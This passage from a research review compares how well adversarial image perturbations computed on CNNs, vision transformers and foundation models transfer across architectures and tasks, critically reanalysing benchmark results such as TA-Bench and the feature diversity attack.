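| ILPD | 81.9 | 44.5 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 26.9 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 29% |

These rates must exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack, because the ViT-B that Benz and colleagues tested misclassifies nearly a fifth of ImageNet's validation images, far more than 4.4%.

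The basic attack fools the seven conventional CNNs about eight times as often as the transformers, and it fools every CNN more often than any transformer. Its lowest success rate on a CNN is 18.9%, on ResNet-152, while its highest on a transformer is 5.2%. The same holds under ILPD, where the lowest CNN rate is 64.7%, on Inception-v3, and the highest transformer rate is 26.9%, on Swin-B.

Within the CNN group, however, a matching architecture does not predict success. The basic attack fools the second ResNet-50, which differs from the source only in its training, on 38.2% of images, compared with 45.0% for VGG-19 and 49.2% for DenseNet-121. The detection results had a similar pattern, with VGG-16 often the better source against ResNet backbones.

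### Whether a feature loss narrows the gap

If intermediate layers hold features that all vision models share, attacking those layers should help most on distant architectures. The ratio in the last column is consistent with this, rising from 12% for I-FGSM to 20% for ILA++ and 29% for ILPD. However, part of the rise occurs because an attack that already fools the CNNs on 72% of images has little room to improve there, so any further gain on the transformers raises the ratio.

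The odds of misclassification (the share of images misclassified divided by the share still classified correctly) are less sensitive to this ceiling. Under I-FGSM, the odds are 0.57 for the CNNs and 0.045 for the transformers, a 13-fold gap. The gap is 15-fold under both ILA++ and ILPD, and 25-fold under NAA. By this measure, the feature attacks make every target easier to fool but do not narrow the gap between the CNNs and the transformers.

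The experiment has no random-noise control. If random noise of the same size would have caused a few of the transformer errors under I-FGSM, the true initial gap was wider than 13-fold, and ILPD may have narrowed it a little.

DI²-FGSM offers a simpler check because its success rate on the CNNs is almost the same as those of NAA and ILA++. On the transformers it reaches 13.2%, compared with 10.3% for NAA and 14.3% for ILA++. Random resizing with an ordinary classification loss therefore does about as well as two of the best-known feature attacks. Another reason the comparison with I-FGSM favors the feature attacks is that Li and colleagues added random noise to the images during the search for NAA, ILA++ and ILPD, but not for I-FGSM.

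ILPD remains clearly ahead of the control, with 23.5% on the transformers, but its advantage doesn't depend on finding a layer with especially general features. When the researchers split the ResNet-50 at its first layer, ILPD still averaged 53.1% over all thirteen targets, compared with 57.1% at the layer they used and 22.4% for I-FGSM. The drop would probably have been larger if ILPD owed its success to shared mid-level features.

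A larger benchmark from the same group, TA-Bench, supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) implemented more than 30 attacks and tested them on ten classifiers, using 5,000 images that all ten classify correctly. They also applied each target's usual resizing and cropping, which slightly weakens attacks and was left out of many earlier papers.

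TA-Bench runs the feature attacks with two kinds of search: plain I-FGSM and a version called the augmented search here, which adds momentum. At every step, the augmented search also adds random noise to the image, resizes it, shifts it by up to three pixels and drops half the patches of the perturbation. These operations require no labels, so they work with both label-free and label-guided losses. They prevent the attack from depending on exact pixel positions in the source network.

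With the plain search and a budget of 8, FIA and NAA computed on ResNet-50 had average success rates of 31.5% and 29.7% over the other nine models, compared with 12.2% for the classification loss. With the augmented search, the classification loss reached 64.3%, slightly higher than FIA at 61.8% and NAA at 62.0%. Random transformations can therefore probably provide much of the benefit that feature losses bring to weaker attacks.

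The benchmark reports per-target results for the augmented search in only a few set-ups. In one, which uses a classification loss computed on ResNet-152 with a budget of 8, the attack fools three conventional CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3) on 93.2% of images on average and the four transformers on 54.2%. The transformer rate is now 58% of the CNN rate, although the odds of success still differ by a factor of about 12. On this evidence, transformers are harder to fool than conventional CNNs by a fairly steady factor in the odds, but a stronger search can still fool them on most images.

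### Where MLP-Mixers fall

The Mixer is a useful extra test because it has neither convolution nor attention. In the ResNet-50 comparison, attacks succeed against it 1.3 to 2.1 times as often as they do against the transformers on average, but far less often than against the conventional CNNs.

Benz and colleagues found the same order with a different set of images and a budget of 16. They used seven steps of the basic label-based attack on a ResNet-50. Their success rate counts every misclassified image, including those the target got wrong before the attack. They also report accuracy on clean images, so the last column below gives an approximate correction, which assumes that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

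| Target | Wrong before attack | Wrong after attack | Newly wrong, as a share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.3% | 80.6% | 77% |
| ResNet-18 (SWSL) | 9.6% | 73.9% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 3.7% | 63.9% | 63% |
| Mixer-L | 20.0% | 34.5% | 18% |
| Mixer-B | 13.8% | 28.4% | 17% |
| ViT-B | 9.3% | 17.7% | 9% |
| ViT-L | 10.7% | 13.6% | 3% |

The correction matters most for Mixer-L, which appears clearly more vulnerable than Mixer-B in the raw figures only because it makes more errors without any attack. For ViT-L, the correction removes most of the attack's apparent success. The attack changes the outcome on only about 3% of the images the model would otherwise classify correctly.

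Training data may explain some of the difference between the Mixers and the transformers. The Mixers, like the source network, were trained only on the standard ImageNet photographs, while the transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. But the two rows marked SWSL suggest that different training data has a limited effect when the architecture stays the same. Those ResNets were pretrained on a huge set of hashtagged images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the attack still fools them on 63% to 71% of the images they otherwise classify correctly.

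Benz and colleagues also suggest why perturbations computed on CNNs might be specific to CNNs. They trained a small CNN, a small fully connected network and a small transformer to distinguish two images, one with a vertical stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The CNN's perturbation repeated stripes across the whole image, because a convolutional network responds to a stripe wherever it appears. The fully connected network's perturbation had mainly one central stripe, and the transformer's consisted of square patches. The CNN was also the easiest to fool. Across two attacks, the perturbation required was between half and about two-thirds the size of the fully connected network's, and less than half the size of the transformer's.

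If the same thing happens with photographs, a CNN-based attack uses much of its perturbation budget on repeated patterns that count as evidence wherever they appear only for a network with the same bias. This would explain the order of the three families, but two striped images are very little evidence, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague.

### Convolutional targets that resist

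Convolution alone does not explain why a target is vulnerable. ConvNeXt-B is convolutional, but the basic attack from ResNet-50 fools it on only 9.7% of images, close to the Mixer's 9.0% and well below the 36.4% average for the conventional CNNs.

Most of the apparent gap between families therefore already appears between the conventional CNNs and ConvNeXt. Under I-FGSM, success drops by 27 points from the conventional CNNs to ConvNeXt and by 32 points from the conventional CNNs to the transformers. The corresponding drops are 41 and 57 points under ILA++, and 37 and 58 points under ILPD. ConvNeXt is still easier to fool than any transformer in all five rows of the first table, so convolution, or something that accompanies it, may account for the rest of the gap.

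ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in both architecture and training. It borrows features from transformers, such as larger filters and a different form of normalisation, and its training follows a modern recipe like those used for transformers. A ResNet-50 trained with the ConvNeXt recipe would help to separate the effects of architecture and training, but neither of the comparisons by Li and colleagues pairs ConvNeXt with a ResNet matched in this way. TA-Bench includes a second modern CNN, EfficientNetV2-M, which responds much like ConvNeXt. Under the augmented search from ResNet-152, the success rates on these two models are 67.6% and 70.8%, about midway between those on the conventional CNNs and the transformers.

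Training also matters among the transformers. The same attack fools BEiT-B on 64.9% of images, compared with 50.5% for ViT-B and 51.5% for DeiT-B, although all three have the same architecture. This difference of 13 to 14 points from training alone is nearly as large as the gap of about 16 points between ConvNeXt and the transformer average.

An earlier comparison, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021), uses a different type of unusual CNN. Big Transfer models (BiT) are large ResNet-style networks that were trained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned, as were the vision transformers in this study. Mahmood and colleagues ran three label-based attacks with a budget of about 16 and recorded the most successful one for each pair of models, using 1,000 images that both models classify correctly. The success rates from convolutional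 sources on ImageNet were as follows, in percent.

| Target | Source: ResNet-50 | Source: ResNet-152 | Source: BiT-50x1 | Source: BiT-152x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 23.8 | 25.9 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| ViT-L | 18.8 | 22.1 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| ViT-L, larger images | 24.7 | 26.6 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| BiT-50x1 | 55.3 | 54.1 | – | 28.0 |
| BiT-152x4 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 24.9 | – |
| ResNet-50 | – | 89.4 | 24.7 | 15.1 |
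| ResNet-152 | 86.7 | – | 18.7 | 12.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about which models are the sources and which are the targets. This report follows the caption of the original table, which agrees with the paper's worked example.

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly between ResNets, BiT models and vision transformers but usually well within each group. The ImageNet figures support only part of this conclusion. Attacks computed on BiT models fool ResNets on only 12% to 25% of images, but attacks computed on ResNets fool the smaller BiT model on 54% to 55%. Attacks also transfer poorly between the two BiT models, as the researchers acknowledge.

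The larger BiT model is the clearest evidence that attack success does not simply depend on whether the target is a convolutional network or a transformer. Like the ResNets used to compute the attacks, BiT is a convolutional network with shortcut connections, yet the attacks fool it on 24% to 27% of images, almost the same as the 19% to 27% for the transformers.

The same table is also evidence against shared training data as the main cause of transfer. The BiT models and the transformers were both pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, yet attacks computed on BiT models fool the transformers on only 8% to 14% of images. Attacks computed on the ResNets fool them more often. Model size could matter, since BiT-152x4 is deep and very wide, but none of the comparisons varies size while holding the training fixed.

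In these results, perturbations from conventional CNNs transfer well to other conventional CNNs, including some trained on very different images, and less well to models that differ in design, size or training recipe. Transfer to transformers is the weakest in most of these comparisons, but transfer to some convolutional networks is nearly as weak. This weakens the view that transfer depends simply on whether the target is convolutional.

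### Label-free feature attacks in TA-Bench

All the results so far come from attacks that need a label. TA-Bench also includes two of the strictly label-free methods, the feature-distance attack of Naseer and colleagues (listed as NRDM) and the Feature Disruptive Attack. It does not list dispersion reduction, which produced most of the cross-task evidence.

Li and colleagues report only averages over targets for these attacks. With ResNet-50 as the source, the nine targets are four convolutional networks (VGG-19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B), the four transformers and Mixer-B. They report accuracies on images that every model classifies correctly without an attack, so the success rates below, in percent, are 100 minus those accuracies.

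| Loss | Needs a label | Plain search, budget 8 | Plain search, budget 16 | Augmented search, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | Yes | 12.2 | 23.0 | 84.7 |
| Feature distance (NRDM) | No | 17.8 | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | No | 14.9 | 33.0 | 85.2 |
| ILA | Yes | 25.2 | 46.5 | 84.6 |
| FIA | Yes | 31.5 | 55.6 | 81.9 |
| NAA | Yes | 29.7 | 69.6 | 84.8 |

With the plain search, both label-free attacks do better than the basic attack on the classifier's loss but much worse than the label-guided feature attacks, as one would expect from earlier results on convolutional targets. The averages don't show whether the label-free attacks had any effect on the transformers, because high success on the four convolutional targets could account for the whole average.

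Unlike the other columns, the last one has averages too high to come from the convolutional targets alone. The Feature Disruptive Attack averages 85.2% over nine targets, so the nine rates add up to about 766. Even if the attack fooled all four convolutional targets on every image, they would contribute only 400. The remaining 366 must come from the four transformers and the Mixer, so the attack's average success rate on these five is at least 73%. The same calculation gives at least 60% for the feature-distance attack. The true figures are probably higher, since ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 are unlikely to have failed on every image.

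Perturbation size alone can't explain these results. With the same budget of 16, the classification loss with the plain search causes errors on only 23.0% of images, averaged over the same nine models. A perturbation of this size is therefore fairly harmless unless the search gives it the right structure.

This is strong evidence against the prediction that label-free attacks collapse outside convolutional networks. The Feature Disruptive Attack uses only the activations of a ResNet-50, yet it makes transformers and a Mixer fail on most images. It also matches an attack that uses the correct label. The features it destroys must matter to the other architectures too, at least when those models were trained on ImageNet.

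The researchers chose the layer for the feature-distance attack by testing the options on 500 separate labelled images, with the benchmark's own models as targets. A real attacker without access to the target could not do this. The Feature Disruptive Attack kept the settings from its original paper, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

A more important limitation is that the result depends on the augmented search. The published cross-task demonstrations used plainer searches, and the benchmark does not establish how much a label-free attack transfers to a transformer with those searches. The earlier attacks may have depended on similarities between CNNs, even though a better search can find perturbations that do not depend on them.

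### Generators trained on a CNN's features

A generator is a network that takes a clean image and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. The attacker trains it on many images by sending its output through the source classifier and rewarding it for disrupting that classifier. The generators GAPF and BIA are trained without labels to change the classifier's mid-layer features, while CDA targets the classifier's final output. TA-Bench used a perturbation budget of 8 to test published versions of all three, each trained against a ResNet-152.

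Here the benchmark reports results for every target. The table gives success rates in percent, converted from the reported accuracies, with separate averages for the three conventional CNNs and the four transformers.

| Attack | Conventional CNNs | EfficientNetV2-M | ConvNeXt-B | Transformers | Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPF (mid-layer features) | 90.7 | 52.9 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| BIA (mid-layer features) | 73.7 | 24.8 | 12.9 | 9.0 | 22.8 |
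| CDA (classifier output) | 58.7 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 13.9 | 19.4 |
| Augmented search (classifier output) | 93.2 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

GAPF and the augmented search are almost equally successful on conventional CNNs, but GAPF fools the transformers only about a third as often. BIA is much better than CDA on conventional CNNs but worse on the transformers. In this comparison, the generators trained on mid-layer features produce perturbations unusually specific to conventional CNNs.

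If the evaluation had left out the newer targets and used only ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, GAPF would have appeared nearly equal to the best attack, and the results could have supported a claim that mid-layer features are universal.

The Feature Disruptive Attack also uses a label-free objective and did very well at the larger budget, so the objective itself isn't to blame. A generator produces its perturbation in one pass, whereas the augmented search takes 100 steps on each image. The generator also can't directly use the random shifts and dropped patches that made the search so effective. A fair test would train a generator with those transformations, or compare both types of attack with the same feature loss.

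BIA is more than twice as successful on the Mixer as on the transformers. Benz and colleagues found that Mixers are extremely vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many images. If a generator's patterns vary little from image to image, this vulnerability may explain the Mixer's failures, though the benchmark did not test this.

### Pixel restoration without labels or a pretrained classifier

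Every source network above learned from ImageNet's labels, even when the attack didn't use them. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2022) trains its source networks without labels. Each is a convolutional autoencoder, which encodes an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and in the main experiments each trains on only 20 images.

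During training, the researchers rotate each image or cut it up and shuffle the pieces like a jigsaw. They also add a small attack that makes restoration harder, and the autoencoder learns to recover the original. To attack an image afterwards, they maximise the autoencoder's restoration error:

maximise ‖F(T(x′)) − x‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here T is the rotation or shuffle and F is the whole autoencoder. The loss uses no label or classifier. It is closely related to the task-agnostic feature attack but doesn't strictly meet the definition, because it measures the error in the reconstructed image rather than the change in an internal layer.

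With the rotation task and a budget of about 25, the attack reduced average accuracy to 26.9% for seven CNNs and 41.1% for four transformers. With the jigsaw task, the averages were 24.8% and 43.4%. The gap between the groups is much smaller than in the ResNet-50 comparison, but the budget is three times as large. Malik and colleagues don't report the classifiers' accuracy on clean images, so these figures can't be turned into exact success rates.

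The transformers in this test are small, and size has a large effect. After the rotation attack, the tiny version of ViT keeps 19.6% accuracy and the next size up keeps 48.6%. This 29-point difference is twice the difference between the CNN and transformer averages. The tiny ViT is easier to fool than ResNet-152 (33.6%) and four of the other CNNs. The two sizes of DeiT keep 40.8% and 55.2%.

The new training method also improved attacks from the convolutional source more against CNNs than against transformers, widening the gap between the two families. Compared with an earlier autoencoder attack that lacked the adversarial step, the rotation version lowered accuracy by a further 16.4 points for CNNs and 10.5 for transformers, and the jigsaw version by a further 18.9 and 8.2 points.

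One experiment by Malik and colleagues addresses whether the attacks transfer because the source and target models were trained on the same photographs. They trained a single autoencoder on about 79,000 paintings and used it to attack ImageNet photographs with a budget of about 20. Average accuracy fell to 30.5% for the CNNs and 42.0% for the transformers. The autoencoder had not been trained on ImageNet's labels or photographs, so the perturbation must exploit something that can also be learned from paintings.

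The experiment has no random-noise control, and random noise at this budget might be enough to confuse small classifiers. The study's weaker attack, the earlier method trained on comics, gives a rough limit on this effect. It used the same budget and left the transformers with 70.4% accuracy, so at least 28 of the points lost to the paintings attack must come from the structure of its perturbation.

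In one of the same study's two tests outside classification, the autoencoder trained on paintings with the rotation task lowered the mAP of the detector DETR from 39.7 to 11.9. DETR uses a transformer to locate objects, but it normally gets its features from a convolutional backbone, so the damage may have occurred before the transformer.

The other target was DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels and tested here on video segmentation. Its score, a version of the IoU measure, fell from 61.8 to 46.9, so DINO kept about three-quarters of its clean score, while DETR kept less than a third. The two scores measure different tasks, however, and DINO's usual video test supplies the correct outline of the object in the first frame, which helps to keep its score up. Even so, a label-free attack from a convolutional source did moderate damage to a transformer on a task other than classification.

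## Attacks computed on transformers

When an attack computed on a ResNet fails on a transformer, the transformer may not rely on the features that the attack disrupted, or it may tolerate perturbations of that size better in general. Computing the attack on a transformer helps to distinguish these explanations. The attack should transfer to convolutional networks (CNNs) if the two families share the disrupted features, but only to other transformers if each family relies on its own features.

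The most direct test comes from Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*. They designed a label-free feature attack for vision transformers, used four of them to compute adversarial images, and tested those images on other transformers, two ResNets and two MLP networks.

### How the feature diversity attack works

The attention weights in a vision transformer are positive and add up to one, so each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common and tends to shrink their differences. For example, if two tokens have the values 5 and 1 in some channel, and the weights are 0.75 for a token's own value and 0.25 for the other's, the new values are 4 and 2. Another round gives 3.5 and 2.5, and after many rounds both would be close to 3.

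Attention alone would therefore make the tokens nearly identical in a deep enough network, an effect known as feature collapse. Each layer counteracts this with a skip connection, which adds the earlier tokens back after the averaging, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and can enlarge the differences again. Gao and colleagues plotted these differences for one image in a 12-layer transformer and found that attention reduced them while the skip connections increased them. Their attack pushes the network towards feature collapse.

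They measure diversity as the distance between the tokens and the average token. For a layer with n tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix z, the diversity is

r(z) = ‖z − 1z₀ᵀ‖, where z₀ = (1/n) zᵀ1

Here 1 is a column of n ones, so 1z₀ᵀ is a matrix in which every token equals the average. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The average is the natural reference because no other single vector is closer to the tokens in total squared distance. The attack then solves

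maximise −Σₖ [log r(Fₖ(x′))]^β subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the chosen layers, and the constant β is meant to imitate how natural collapse speeds up. The minus sign means the search lowers diversity. Gao and colleagues call the average token the low-frequency part of the features and the remainder the high-frequency part. These frequencies describe variation among tokens, so removing the high ones differs from blurring the photograph.

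The feature diversity attack is closely related to dispersion reduction, which lowers the standard deviation of all the numbers in a feature map. But the feature diversity attack only removes differences between places in the image, not between channels. For example, if a layer has two identical tokens, (5, 1) and (5, 1), the diversity is already zero, but dispersion reduction could still lower the standard deviation of the four numbers, which is 2.

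Gao and colleagues measure the tokens just after the layer's second normalisation, after attention and the skip connection but before the feed-forward network. They argue that the final answer is less sensitive to the feed-forward output, and that features before normalisation are on an unsuitable scale. Normalisation also fixes the overall size of each token before a learned rescaling, so the search can't reduce diversity simply by shrinking every token towards zero.

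Gao and colleagues' mathematical argument for collapse has a gap. They decompose the attention matrix into singular values and claim that none exceeds 1, so that attention weakens everything except the average. That bound holds for the matrix's eigenvalues but not for its singular values. If all n tokens attend only to the first one, for example, the largest singular value is √n. Their empirical evidence is stronger, since nearly all the values they plotted from about layer 4 onwards were close to zero, with a single value at one.

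### Choosing the layers

Attacking every layer weakened the effect, so Gao and colleagues used a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) to choose among them. They ran 50 clean images through a distilled version of the transformer DeiT-B. For each layer, they built a table of how similar its features were for every pair of images. Two layers count as similar if their tables agree:

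CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the tables for the two layers. HSIC centres both tables, multiplies their matching entries and sums the products, so CKA behaves much like a correlation.

The layers fell into three groups. Gao and colleagues attacked the middle group, layers 5 to 9, because they judged that the first group, layers 0 to 4, held too little information for classification and that the last group was too specific to the model's own classifier. They used the same layers for most of the other transformers. For CaiT, which is deeper, they used layers 17 to 20 because its second group starts later.

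For ViT-L, they departed from the rule and attacked layers 5 to 12 because they considered the second group too model-specific in that network. CKA scores between layers of one model can't establish this, so the choice probably drew on trial attacks. Nor are these scores evidence that a ResNet has similar features. Attacks on CNNs also tend to work best on middle layers, but layers at similar depths don't necessarily contain similar features.

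### Fooling rates on transformers, ResNets and MLPs

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16 and 30 steps of size 3. The table gives fooling rates in percent for the feature diversity attack alone, reconstructed from the published results table. A dash marks a white-box test or an entry that cannot be confidently matched to its row.

| Target | Source: ViT-L | Source: DeiT-B distilled | Source: CaiT-S | Source: ConViT-B | SAGA from DeiT-B distilled |
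|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | – | 20.2 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| DeiT-B | 56.5 | 68.0 | 54.7 | 67.6 | 13.1 |
| CaiT-XXS | 69.0 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 65.4 | 21.3 |
| ConViT-S | 59.0 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 45.4 | – | – | 24.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.9 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 18.3 |
| Mixer-B | 64.6 | 58.2 | 48.7 | 64.5 | 12 |
| ResMLP-24 | 67.2 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 79.7 | 21.6 |

The attack clearly transfers to the ResNets, but it fools them less often than it fools the two MLP networks and most of the transformers. ViT-L is the exception among the transformers. Attacks from the other three sources fool it on only 17% to 22% of images, less often than they fool ResNet-101.

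Gao and colleagues did not run a random-noise control, but the last column offers a rough substitute. It covers SAGA, a label-based attack that Mahmood and colleagues designed to fool a known combination of a CNN and a transformer. SAGA transfers badly here, and its rates on the four non-transformers hardly depend on the source. For example, ResNet-50 fails on 24.8% of images when the source is ViT-L, 24.3% when it is distilled DeiT-B and 24.4% when it is ConViT-B. If SAGA exploited something specific to each source, these rates should vary more. They probably show how often ResNet-50 fails under almost any such disturbance.

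With distilled DeiT-B as the source, the feature diversity attack exceeds this reference by 21 points on both ResNets, 46 on Mixer-B, 53 on ResMLP and 55 on DeiT-B, but only 14 on ViT-L. With ViT-L as the source, the excess on the ResNets falls to about 13 points. A substantial part of the raw fooling rate on ResNets is therefore probably due to ordinary fragility. The reference is imperfect because Gao and colleagues kept the other attacks' original settings, which may not all match the budget of 16.

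The MLPs are about as vulnerable to the attack as the smaller transformers, but the attack is much less effective on ResNets. This suggests that transformers share more of the disrupted features with MLPs than with conventional CNNs.

Gao and colleagues attribute the high rates on MLPs to the feed-forward layers that transformers and MLPs share. Another possible explanation is that both designs cut the image into square patches, so a perturbation that fits one patch grid may also fit the other. Neither explanation has been tested. General fragility is less likely to explain the high rate on Mixer-B, which has the second-lowest reference rate in the table.

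Success also varied by source model. Attacks computed on ConViT-B fooled ResNet-101 most often (42.5%), followed by those from distilled DeiT-B (39.4%), CaiT-S (34.8%) and ViT-L (30.9%). ConViT's early layers partly imitate convolution, and the distilled DeiT learned partly from the outputs of a convolutional teacher, so some influence from CNNs may make a transformer a better source for attacking them. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because there were just four sources and they also differ in size and training data.

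### Attacks on transformers that do need labels

Pay No Attention (PNA) is the strongest label-based attack in the comparison. It raises the usual classification loss but treats the attention weights as fixed when computing the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. This presumably keeps the perturbation from relying on details of one model's attention.

With ViT-L as the source, the feature diversity attack beats PNA by 12 points on Mixer-B (64.6% against 52.4%) and by 14 on ResMLP (67.2% against 53.3%). With the other three sources, it leads by 1 to 3 points on these two targets. On ResNet-101, it leads by 2 points with ViT-L as the source, 6 with distilled DeiT-B and 4 with CaiT-S. The label-free attack is therefore competitive with a good label-based one, but most of its leads are small for a test with 1,000 images.

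With ConViT-B as the source, Gao and colleagues' attack reached a fooling rate of 64.5% on Mixer-B, compared with 61.8% for PNA and 29.1% for the momentum attack MI-FGSM. They write that their rate "almost doubled compared to other methods", which is roughly true for MI-FGSM but not for PNA.

Adding momentum to the feature diversity attack strengthened it further. When computed on distilled DeiT-B, the combined attack fooled ResNet-101 on 54.1% of images, up from 39.4%, and ResMLP on 86.8%, up from 74.3%. The combined attack is no longer label-free if it keeps MI-FGSM's usual classification loss.

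*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced another competing method, the self-ensemble attack. It applies a classifier to the output of every block instead of only the last, which turns one network into a set of shallower and deeper classifiers, and attacks them all with a joint loss. Computing the loss requires the correct label, so this is a label-guided feature attack.

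Early layers were not trained to feed the final classifier directly, so the full method adds a small module that adapts their tokens. The researchers train this module for one epoch on ImageNet while the rest of the source model stays fixed. Gao and colleagues left the module out of their comparison because it requires this extra training. That is fair for comparing the resources attacks need, but the low self-ensemble rates they report don't describe the full method.

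Those rates also look odd because, with ViT-L as the source, self-ensemble and another label-based attack, ATA, have identical fooling rates on five targets: 20.5% on ResNet-50, 14.5% on ResNet-101, 14.9% on Mixer-B, 21.5% on ResMLP and 13.0% on the transformer TNT-S. Either both attacks had no real effect on these models, or one set of figures is a copying error. If the attacks had no real effect, the rates would be another estimate of the background failure rate, close to SAGA's. In either case, they are a poor basis for claims about how much better the new attack is.

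Later work suggests that the attack method limits transfer from transformers to CNNs as much as the source architecture does. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) computes each perturbation on several transformers at once and alters each model during the search, so that the perturbation can't depend on any model's exact behaviour. On CNN targets, its average success rate was 15.3% higher than the best earlier method's.

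### From transformer classifiers to other tasks

Gao and colleagues also computed their attack on three sizes of DeiT and tested it on models for detection, segmentation, pose estimation and depth estimation. The results below are for DeiT-S as the source.

| Target | Task | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Object detection | mAP | 44.03 | 14.80 |
| SegFormer | Segmentation | mIoU | 78.56 | 30.22 |
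| SegFormer | Segmentation | Mean accuracy | 85.43 | 36.76 |
| ViTPose-B | Pose estimation | Average precision | 75.53 | 44.11 |
| ViTPose-B | Pose estimation | Average recall | 80.96 | 50.14 |
| Swin-v2-MIM | Depth estimation | Absolute relative error | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| Swin-v2-MIM | Depth estimation | Squared relative error | 4.38 | 7.24 |

In depth estimation, the absolute relative error (higher is worse) grew by about a third. DETR's score fell to 34% of its clean value, SegFormer's to 38%, and the pose estimator's average precision to 58%. The size of the source model hardly mattered. With DeiT-B as the source, DETR scored 15.50 and SegFormer 29.62.

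DETR is potentially the most informative target. Gao and colleagues list it among transformer-based models without naming its backbone, which is normally convolutional. If they tested such a version, as is likely, a label-free attack transferred both from a transformer to a convolutional backbone and from classification to detection. The dispersion reduction perturbations also transferred from classification to detection, but they were computed on CNN classifiers and disabled CNN-based detectors.

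The other three targets have transformer backbones, so they differ from the source in task but not in architecture family. ViTPose-B uses a plain vision transformer much like DeiT, yet it kept more of its score than SegFormer, which is less similar to DeiT. The scores measure different things, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the attack does more damage to models whose architecture is closer to the source's.

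The experiment includes no convolutional source, no label-based attack and no random noise. Without a convolutional source, we cannot tell whether a transformer is a better starting point than a ResNet for attacking these models. A label-based attack is also a relevant comparison because, in the tests on convolutional detectors, label-based attacks did most of the damage that feature attacks did. Random noise could account for part of the loss in detection and pose estimation, which depend on small details.

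### Foundation models and the systems built on them

A vision foundation model is a large pretrained network that developers reuse for many tasks, often without changing its weights. Pulfer and colleagues studied how label-free attacks computed on such a model affect systems that contain it. Their attack minimises the cosine similarity between features, after subtracting the average feature of a set of training images. Without this subtraction, the features of some models all point in roughly the same direction, so cosine similarity is a poor measure of how different two images are.

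The perturbation budget was 8, and the researchers adjusted the attacked images to a fixed quality level at which the typical pixel changes by only about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. On DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, these changes lowered classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and segmentation from 81.4 to 11.6 mIoU.

These figures come from attacking the patch tokens. Attacking only the class token was less effective, leaving 7.9% accuracy and 19.2 mIoU. Segmentation needs the information that patch tokens carry about each part of the image, and attention evidently passes the damage on to the class token. An attack designed for segmentation reduced mIoU to 9.2, slightly lower than the patch-token attack did, but left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

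The same approach also degraded systems with much larger components downstream. PaliGemma, which answers questions and writes captions, combines the image encoder SigLIP with a language model. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked only SigLIP, the captioning score (CIDEr) fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, partly because guessing gets many of them right. In image retrieval, mAP on the easiest queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6 with the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2 to 7.4 with the largest.

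In all these tests the attacker had the exact weights of the image encoder, so the damage mainly confirms that the tasks depend on the features. The same is true of the damage that Silva and colleagues reported after attacking a transformer's attention.

### Transfer between foundation models

Pulfer and colleagues then tested transfer among 18 foundation models. All were vision transformers with patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, and all except the DINOv2 models were trained on ImageNet. They differed mainly in size and pretraining task. MAE, for example, learns to reconstruct hidden patches, while DINO learns to give matching outputs for different views of an image.

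Attacks mostly did not transfer easily among these models, which suggests that a shared architecture does not produce the same exploitable features. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes with the same pretraining method, but it was still inconsistent. The DINO and MSN models were the most susceptible, and the researchers found no clear pattern behind the successful cases. Task-specific attacks transferred no more reliably.

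This is evidence against the idea that each architectural family has a single set of vulnerable features. Models can share an architecture and even their training images and still respond to different perturbations. But the attack was small and its search was simple. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping an attacked image can undo the effect. In the tests from convolutional sources, random resizing and similar transformations during the search greatly increased transfer, and they might do so here.

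Fine-tuning is a stricter test because source and target start from the same weights. The researchers adapted three models to ImageNet in two ways and attacked them with images computed on the original versions. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes.

| Model | Attack | Original weights | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
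| DINOv2 | Label-free | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | Label-free | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Label-free | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | Task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

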